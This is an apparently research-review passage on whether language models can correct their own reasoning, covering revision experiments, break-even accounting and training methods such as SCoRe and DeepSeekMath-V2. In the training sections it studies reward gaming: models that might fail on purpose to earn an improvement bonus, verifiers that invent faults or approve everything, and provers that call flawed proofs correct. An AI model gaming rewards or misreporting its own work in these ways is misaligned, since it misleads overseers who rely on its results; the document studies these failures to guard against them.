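Some of the early gains came from revising only the wrong answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier experiments identified these by comparing each answer with the reference answer. Reflexion did this on HotpotQA. Because this method leaves correct answers unchanged, accuracy can't fall.

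Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this help.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised only if wrong | Revised without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

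Random guessing could account for most of the 14-point gain on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, so picking at random among those not yet tried would correct a quarter of the initially wrong answers in the first round and another quarter in the second. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

The large losses without help may partly reflect the original prompt, which told the model to "find problems with your answer" and so presumed that there were some. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%. On 200 questions, that is a loss of one to three answers, which could easily be due to chance. Llama-2's accuracy fell much further, from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% depending on the prompt. The experiments are good evidence that these models couldn't improve their reasoning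 by rereading it, but they don't show that every model gets substantially worse.

### What a fair test requires

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that papers on self-correction often mix up three questions that each need a different experiment.

| Question | First answer | Feedback | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its answer unaided? | The best it can produce | From the same model, with no new information | The first answer |
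| Can it improve its answer with outside help? | The best it can produce with the same help, where possible | From tools, sources or training | The first answer |
| Is revision the best use of the computation? | Any | Any realistic source | Other methods at about the same cost |

None of these experiments may use the reference answer as feedback, because a real user wouldn't have it.

Revision needs to be tested on strong first answers, because a weak first prompt can exaggerate its benefit. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%, largely because the feedback pointed out which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the words at the start, a single call covered 81.8%, and revising those better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

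The CRITIC results also change under this rule. ChatGPT's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 32.7% to 40.3% when it used search only to check its answer. When it also used search to write the first answer, it scored 39.1% before revision and 37.9% after. On the other two sets of factual questions, revision still added at least eight points to answers that had used search. Checking therefore helped on some questions, but the gain on HotpotQA seems to have come simply from access to search.

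Evaluations of revision omit a comparison at equal compute more often than any other. One round of critique and revision takes three calls, so a natural baseline is a majority vote among three independent answers. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for debate, a method in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 used nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%, and a vote among only three reached 82.5%. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, though, because later calls in a loop also process all the earlier text.

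Voting requires answers that can match, so it isn't an alternative to refinement for essays or dialogue. On such tasks, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined output with four first drafts from ChatGPT, and people still preferred the refined one. This result is one of the better arguments for Self-Refine, although the weak first prompts may also have affected it.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024. They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers using only its own prompted feedback, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, if a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. Revision worked well when models had reliable outside feedback. It also worked well after large-scale training in revision, which the next section covers.

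### Counting repairs and damage

The change in accuracy depends on three numbers. Suppose a model answers $N$ questions and gets a share $a$ of them right. If $h$ is the harm rate, revision spoils $h \cdot aN$ answers. If $r$ is the recovery rate, it repairs $r(1-a)N$. Subtracting and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Zhang used this accounting in a September 2026 study of 29 open models. The benchmarks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether given correlations support a causal claim). Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K. Of 1,319 answers, 230 were right at first and 1,089 were wrong. Revision repaired 381 and spoiled 44, so

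$$r = \frac{381}{1089} = 35.0\%, \qquad h = \frac{44}{230} = 19.1\%$$

$$\Delta = 0.826 \times 0.350 - 0.174 \times 0.191 \approx 0.255$$

Accuracy rose by 25.5 points, even though revision turned almost one in five correct answers into wrong ones. The overall loss was small because few of the model's original answers were correct.

A much more careful reviser can still lose. With a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 2%, the gain at 50% initial accuracy is

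$$0.5 \times 0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.14$$

or 14 points. At 95%, the same rates give

$$0.05 \times 0.30 - 0.95 \times 0.02 = -0.004$$

a loss of 0.4 points. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the initial accuracy at which revision stops paying:

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

For rates of 30% and 2%, this is about 94%. The table applies the formula to five of Zhang's results.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
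|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models recovered the same share of their errors, but the larger one lost accuracy because it had far more correct answers that revision could make wrong. The break-even point is only a guide because it can change with the first prompt. A better prompt would remove some of the easy errors, and the recovery rate on the rest would probably be lower.

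Even after revision, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 43.0% in Zhang's set-up, well below the 67.3% that Pushkin and colleagues got from it with the question alone. Most of the gain from revision probably came from work that the model could have done in the first call with a better prompt. Other capable models also started very low in Zhang's study, including Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9%, so the GSM8K results provide little evidence about how revision affects good first answers.

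Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Some of the large drops look more like formatting failures than bad judgement. On BoolQ, the 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, which is worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Unreadable answers count as wrong and may explain part of the fall.

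The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models fixed on BoolQ and tried five requests, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch increased changes from right to wrong answers more than changes from wrong to right.

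### Tasks where checking is easy

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026) reports much better results for unaided revision on some tasks. The clearest examples are satisfiability problems. The model receives a list of clauses, such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and must assign true or false to every variable so that all the clauses hold. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

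The study didn't make the comparison in the last column below. The column estimates the success rate of two independent attempts, $1-(1-a)^2$, if a program checks both and keeps one that works.

| Model | First answer | After revision | Two attempts and a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95% |
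| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

The estimates are probably too high, because a model that gets a formula wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. They still show how much a second attempt might help without any reflection. The revision prompt also told the model to check every clause, which the first prompt did not. The models clearly benefited from the second pass and changed very few correct answers to wrong ones (6% for Mistral and under 1% for the others), but revision may not have been the best use of the extra call.

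On tasks other than satisfiability, revision brought a statistically significant improvement in 14 of 30 comparisons, while the score fell in four. One of those four was in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in almost 99% of turns and did worse, apparently because it replaced good clues along with bad ones.

The study reports spoiled answers, those changed from right to wrong, as a share of all questions, which makes the harm look small. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Haiku spoiled 8.5% of all answers. But only 11% were right initially, so it spoiled 77% of its correct answers. Three of the other four models also spoiled more than half of theirs. Their accuracy still rose by 3 to 7 points, because they repaired 10% to 19% of a much larger number of wrong answers. These rates look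 much like those of a model guessing again on a multiple-choice question, which would usually lose a lucky first answer and occasionally gain one.

To find out which tasks benefit, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of problem from a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks on how easy the answers were to check and how much reasoning the problems required. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains, since the house puzzles rated below average on it. The correlations were also weaker for most individual models. They support a general tendency, but a developer can't use them to predict whether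 a particular task will gain.

#### An open-ended test

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The obvious answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Many different new items could be valid, but the rules were strict. Each item needed an obvious but wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not be copied from published versions of the test.

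Only 59 of 256 first attempts (23%) were valid. After each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong and tried again, which raised the average pass rate to 44%. Of the 567 new attempts that failed, 85% broke the same kind of rule as before. Chance alone would have produced 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. The difference of about 11 points is evidence that the models didn't learn much from their mistakes, but the effect is far smaller than the 85% alone suggests. When successful attempts are included, about 61% of all revisions repeated the original failure.

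The researchers also tried just asking for a replacement item, which did about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection they tested. Much of the gain therefore probably came from having another try. One model, o4-mini, submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads that is one of the test's original items, and wrote that it wasn't part of the test. On its second attempt, it defended the riddle and submitted it again.

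These results fit the idea that a model's ability to revise is limited mainly by its ability to check its answers. A model can check a satisfiability answer using only the problem and the answer, but to check whether a trick question is new, it must recall published ones and notice any match. Weatherhead and colleagues retried only items that outside judges had rejected, so their experiment couldn't show whether revision harms valid items. The judges were also language models, and their agreement with people was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54).

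### Never, always or selectively

A developer with a fixed revision prompt can keep every first answer, revise every answer, or revise only some. Zhang tested selective revision with a gate, a small classifier that predicts from the first answer whether revising it would help. Its inputs include the model's confidence, the length of the response and whether the answer is in the right format. The gate runs before the second call, so it can avoid that call when revision is unlikely to help. A rule that compares both answers might choose better, but it requires generating every revision.

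| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

Each policy gives the best results in some cases. A gate beats always revising only if it blocks more harmful revisions than useful ones. For Llama, it appears to have blocked 20 of the 44 harmful revisions and 12 of the 381 useful ones, a net gain of eight answers, or 0.6 points. Nearly all of Llama's improvement came from revising rather than from the gate. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lost 8.5 points, while revising with the gate gained 5.2. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate missed a gain of almost 28 points from revising.

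Zhang's selection procedure chose a policy for each model and benchmark, and in 10 of 82 cases that policy did worse than never revising. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was built and tested on separate data. The large BoolQ gain in particular needs a clean replication.

A rule for accepting revisions can also be so cautious that revision does nothing. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had to reply either "keep" or "change", with "keep" as the default. The same 533 answers were correct before and after the second pass, which used an extra call per question.

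The right choice also depends on how bad a spoiled answer is. If spoiling one costs $\lambda$ times as much as repairing one is worth, the break-even accuracy becomes

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r + \lambda h}$$

With a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 2%, counting each spoiled answer three times as heavily as each repaired one ($\lambda = 3$) lowers the initial accuracy above which revision does net harm from about 94% to 83%. Zhang's results all weight the two equally. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough for a rough estimate of both rates, though a model with high initial accuracy will supply few wrong answers for measuring recovery. If revision spoils and repairs similar numbers of answers, McNemar's test can check whether the difference is likely to be chance. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the test gives a value of only 0.3, so the small loss could easily be chance, and the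 second pass used extra tokens without improving accuracy.

### Long loops in mathematics

The most successful loops run for many rounds and have a strict rule for acceptance. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies one to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a proof and improves it once. The same model, given a different prompt, checks the proof and lists errors and gaps, then revises the proof in response. The loop accepts a proof only after it passes this check five times in a row, and abandons it after ten failures in a row.

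With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Choosing the best of 32 separate attempts had given the same models only 21% to 38% of the marks. That is a far stronger baseline than a single answer, but the loop can also use a great many calls, so the two methods may not have used equal compute. The result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models can't correct their own reasoning. However, the setup differed from the 2023 experiments in almost every respect. The models were much stronger, the verifier had detailed instructions, and a solution needed more than one favourable review to be accepted.

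Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which the company described in February 2026, divides the work among a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini. Its developers applied it to 700 problems marked as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports that the project settled 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding solutions already in the literature.

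The same project shows how much a verifier can miss on research problems. Human experts graded 200 of the solutions that had passed Aletheia's own checks and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Many of the rest were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Such a loop can still be valuable to a mathematician, but only one who is willing to read every proof it accepts.

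## Training a model to check and revise its own work

A developer can train a model to revise its answers by having it imitate examples of mistakes being corrected, but this often fails. More recent methods reward the model for improving its answers, judging them correctly, or writing criticism that helps it fix them.

### Why imitating corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems and then review its answers. They made two training sets from the results. One followed STaR and kept only the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer during review. The other paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem from a different attempt. They also made a version of each set with extra pairs in which both answers were right, which should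 teach the model not to change correct answers.

| Training examples | First answer | After revision | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30% | 10% |
| Successful reviews | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35% | 12% |
| Successful reviews and right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 7% | 11% |
| Wrong–right and right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

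After training only on successful reviews, the model changed more than a third of its correct answers to wrong ones, probably because every training example contained a change. Adding right–right pairs made this less common, but also taught the model to make fewer changes. In the last row, revision corrected no wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong.

The other problem is that the mistakes in the examples are not the ones the trained model makes. As Kumar and colleagues trained the model on the wrong–right pairs, it got better at correcting the original model's answers, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own. With code, training on such pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

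Training on old mistakes is also a problem in reinforcement learning. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes wrong answers from runs that later succeeded and turns each into a separate training prompt to revise or judge it. Collecting these answers once, at the start, worked much worse than collecting new ones throughout training, because the model soon stopped making the old mistakes.

### SCoRe: a bonus for improvement

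Reinforcement learning solves the mismatch because the model works on its own current mistakes. But the model can still learn to change nothing. If training rewards correct second answers, the model can earn the reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, which works as well on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow.

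Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, $y_2$, and penalises changes to the first:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y_2) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big]$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term measures how far the model's first answers to problem $x$ have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Since the first answers can hardly improve, the model has to revise them to increase its reward.

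The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the rewards are as follows.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first | Reward for second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

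A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a higher total than two right answers, so a model could in principle learn to fail on purpose and then correct itself. There is no sign that this happened, since first answers were 60.0% correct both with and without the bonus.

After SCoRe, revision raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 60.0% to 64.4%. The harm rate fell from 30% to 2%, and the recovery rate rose from 10% to 14.5%. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculated the product, 192, but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and correctly found that 24 leaves a remainder of 3. On HumanEval, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

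The paper reports a gain of 23 points in mathematics, but this compares SCoRe with the original model's revised answers, which were much worse than its first ones. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which reached 61.8% without any revision. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 of the 500 test problems, but required a second call to the model. SCoRe did better when the number of samples was equal. With 32 samples per problem, a majority vote among independent answers gained 7.4 points, while a vote that used half the samples for revisions gained 10.5.

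SCoRe's special features may also matter less on other models. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) re-implemented SCoRe on two small open models, and it did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts (63.9% against 64.0% on one model, 35.2% against 35.4% on the other). The original code was not public, so their version may differ from the original. Their own method, in which the model first judges its answer and revises only if it finds an error, reached 65.2% and 36.7%.

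### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, asked whether practice at checking alone would improve a model's first answers. In each round of training:

1. The model answers a set of mathematics problems several times each.
2. A program marks the answers by comparing them with the known ones.
3. The researchers discard malformed answers and any problem the model never solved, then choose equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
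4. The model sees a problem with one of its answers and judges whether the answer is correct.
5. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the program's.

Because half the answers are wrong, a model that approves everything gets only half the possible reward. The model receives no reward for solving problems. The researchers compared this training with ordinary training on correct answers, using three Qwen2.5 models and six mathematics benchmarks.

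| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The 7B model trained to check was almost as accurate as the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. But the comparison doesn't include the length of the untrained models' responses, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from better checking and how much from avoiding the extra length that training to solve can produce.

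The baseline training also seems to have been fairly weak, at least for the smallest model. With majority voting, the untrained 1.5B model scored 52.2% on Math500, and training to solve raised this only to 54.2%. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues raised the same model's average accuracy from 53.2% to 61.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning on different data. The 7B averages also obscure differences between benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the model trained to solve reached 18.1% and the one trained to check only 11.7%.

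Training the models to solve problems did not reliably make them better at checking solutions. The researchers tested this by having the models judge solutions written by a distilled R1 model. Training the 3B model to solve problems lowered its judging accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training it to check solutions instead raised accuracy to 65.7%. For the 7B model, the two kinds of training helped about equally, raising accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8% with training to solve and to 69.5% with training to check.

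#### What checking practice could teach

Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to check recognises when its reasoning is going wrong and wastes less text on checks that change nothing. To test this, they had models continue partial solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model trained to check reached the right answer significantly more often than the other two models, while training to solve barely helped.

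A simpler explanation is that checking an answer often means solving the problem again. To judge whether 17 × 24 is 398, a model can redo the multiplication, so rewarding a correct verdict also reinforces correct multiplication. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, training a model to reflect can improve its forward reasoning, so a better first answer doesn't show which of the two behaviours the developer trained.

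Alternating between solving and checking during training gave the best average for two of the three models. The averages for the three models were 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. *V1* (2026) reports a similar benefit in programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct used half of its training attempts to write programs and half to compare pairs of them. Its first answers were 2.7 to 8.7 points more accurate on three benchmarks than when it used all its attempts to write programs.

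However, when Liu, Zhou and colleagues added only checking prompts to ordinary training, first-answer accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 10.4% to 6.3%, a difference of little more than one problem out of thirty. Overall, it is plausible that checking practice improves first answers, but these experiments all used models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Training the criticism as well as the verdict

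Known answers can train a model to judge whether a solution is correct, but not to criticise it in more detail, because they don't show where the solution went wrong. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) gets this information from reference solutions. A model that can't find a mistake on its own may find it easily by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

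Their method uses two copies of one model. The verifier sees a problem and an attempted solution, while the teacher also sees the reference solution. The verifier writes a verdict and criticism, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^{*}(\cdot \mid x, y, y^{*})\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}(\theta)$$

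where $V_\theta$ is the verifier, $V^*$ is the teacher, $y$ is the attempt and $y^*$ is the reference solution. $D$ measures the difference between their probabilities. The last term gives a reward for correct verdicts, with a weight of $\lambda$. The verifier learns from criticism it has written itself, so it doesn't have the mismatch that spoils imitation. When Wu and Raghunathan instead fine-tuned it on criticism the teacher had written, revision didn't improve.

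They tested the verifier on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. The same model wrote the solutions and revised them for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stopped rising, and rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped very little. With the full method, accuracy kept rising over the 20 rounds. It reached 27.4% on the "Hard" problems, compared with 20.6% for the untrained verifier. On the "Hardest" problems, which the model had failed in all 32 attempts, it reached 5.5%. The abstract's claim that the method "roughly doubles accuracy on hard math" fits the "Hardest" group better than the "Hard" one.

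The gain on science questions was much larger. On the hardest group, accuracy was 1.5% without revision, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. The far larger Qwen3-235B scored 8.0% on these questions without revision.

Part of the benefit came from the criticism itself. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the verdicts with correct ones and varied only the criticism. On the Hard problems, an untrained verifier's comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. At the same acceptance rate, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was also three to five times as high with the trained verifier.

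#### Training the solver inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then kept the trained verifier fixed and trained the model that writes the solutions, starting from one that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. The model attempted a problem, received criticism and revised its solution. They rewarded it if the final solution was correct.

The model's first answers also improved, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones. Further ordinary training gave no gain. One likely reason for the improvement is that criticism lets the model solve, and so learn from, problems it would otherwise always fail.

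First-answer accuracy improved even without the trained verifier. Averaged over the two groups, it rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the model criticised its own solutions, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-criticism.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding honest self-assessment

A proof has no final answer for a program to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs, then used its grades to train a model that writes them. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists any faults it finds and gives a score $s'$. If the expert score is $s$, the verifier's reward is

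$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that its response follows the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on the faults the verifier lists. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier can invent a fault, score the proof 0 and receive the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on a set of the verifier's criticisms that experts had scored. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they would also have risen if the verifier had only learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rated highly, whether or not the faults were real.

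The model that writes proofs had a related problem. It could use outside criticism, but when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. Its training reward therefore includes the self-assessment:

$$R = 0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}}\, R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the rating of the written self-assessment. If $R_{\text{meta}}$ is always 1, the rewards are as follows.

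| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives a higher reward for reporting a failure than for hiding it, but a far higher reward for a good proof than for an honest report of a bad one. It therefore cannot increase its reward by writing bad proofs just to assess them accurately.

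As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs automatically by having the verifier examine each one many times and using the meta-verifier to confirm the faults the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones.

Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each proof, or 4,160 responses before the first revision.

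It is hard to tell how much the special training contributed. Huang and Yang's loop in the previous section also solved five of the six Olympiad problems, using commercial models without this training. Shao and colleagues report that proofs improved over up to eight attempts and that the model could pick out its better ones, but their own verifier graded the proofs in that test. They don't report competition results without the meta-verifier or the reward for self-assessment.

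### Three ways the training goes wrong

**Empty checks** result when training rewards or demonstrates the appearance of checking. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) fine-tuned a model on replies rewritten to include checks, then had it play unfamiliar games. The model checked its proposed rules against the record in 12 of 68 replies before training and 559 of 678 after. But when something surprising happened, the share of replies that compared and tested possible explanations hardly changed (4 of 75 before, 42 of 597 after). The typical reply also became more than three times as long. The paper concludes only that the model checked more often.

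A model that both answers and awards the reward may learn to **approve everything**. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow detailed instructions and had it judge whether it had met each requirement. Its score on an independent test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The reward could rise through better responses or more lenient judgements, and the training did not distinguish between the two. After the researchers added judgements with known labels and a penalty for approving parts of responses that had failed overall, the score rose to 77.0%. With a separate, stronger judge, it reached 84.0% after 200 steps.

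*V1* describes two variations on this failure. A verifier can give every solution a middling score to avoid large errors, and the model can write empty programs because they are easy to judge correctly. To prevent this, *V1* rewarded only confident scores close to the truth and trained on pairs that included at least one correct program.

**Needless changes** come from training on too many corrections and too few answers that should stay the same. SCoRe discourages them by penalizing the model for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and PAG adds a check before each revision. However, a large penalty can teach the model to change nothing, and a check prevents needless changes only if it is accurate.

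The main methods need different data and guard against different failures.

| Method | Data needed | What earns the reward | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Problems with known answers or tests | Correct answers and improvement between them | Repeating the first answer |
| Learning to Self-Verify | Problems with known answers | Correct verdicts | Approving everything |
| Self-Trained Verification | Problems with reference solutions | Correct verdicts; training also imitates informed criticism | Vague criticism and inflated scores |
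| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores for proofs and criticisms | Good proofs and accurate self-assessment | Invented faults and false claims of success |

### Where the gains appear

Training can improve a model's first answer, which needs no extra call, or its revisions, which need at least one. The next table compares each method with ordinary reinforcement learning in the same study. In the REVES rows, the model makes up to four attempts and stops based on its own confidence. In the last row, the new method also uses the trained verifier during revision.

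| Method and benchmark | Ordinary training, first answer | Ordinary training, revised | New method, first answer | New method, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, MATH | 61.8% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| PAG, Math500, 1.5B model | 61.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| REVES, Math500, 7B model | 76.1% | 78.6% | 76.8% | 76.2% |
| REVES, AIME 2025, 7B model | 10.4% | 12.5% | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Alternating solving and checking, 7B model | 38.9% | – | 40.3% | – |
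| Training inside the loop, hard mathematics | 23.7% | 30.4% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

All of SCoRe's gain comes from the revision, as does most of PAG's. The gain from alternating solving and checking was measured only in the first answer, because the study didn't test separate revisions. Only training inside the loop produced a large gain in both the first answer and the revision.

The benefit of REVES also depends on how the revision loop is stopped. When a program stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the reference, REVES reached 94.7% on Math500 within 32 attempts, compared with 85.9% for ordinary training. When the model's own confidence was used instead, with four attempts, REVES did slightly worse than ordinary training. In programming, where public test cases can be used to decide when to stop, it scored 29.5% on LiveCodeBench within 32 attempts, compared with 23.0% for ordinary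 training. Training in revision is therefore more likely to help where users will have such tests.

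## Measuring what reflection inside a trace adds

The checks that reasoning models make within a trace take up many tokens, and researchers disagree about how much they improve the final answer.

### The "aha moment"

The dispute began when DeepSeek's developers reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero. They published a trace in which the model stopped partway through a problem to re-evaluate its steps. The trace suggested that reinforcement learning had taught the model to notice and correct its own mistakes.

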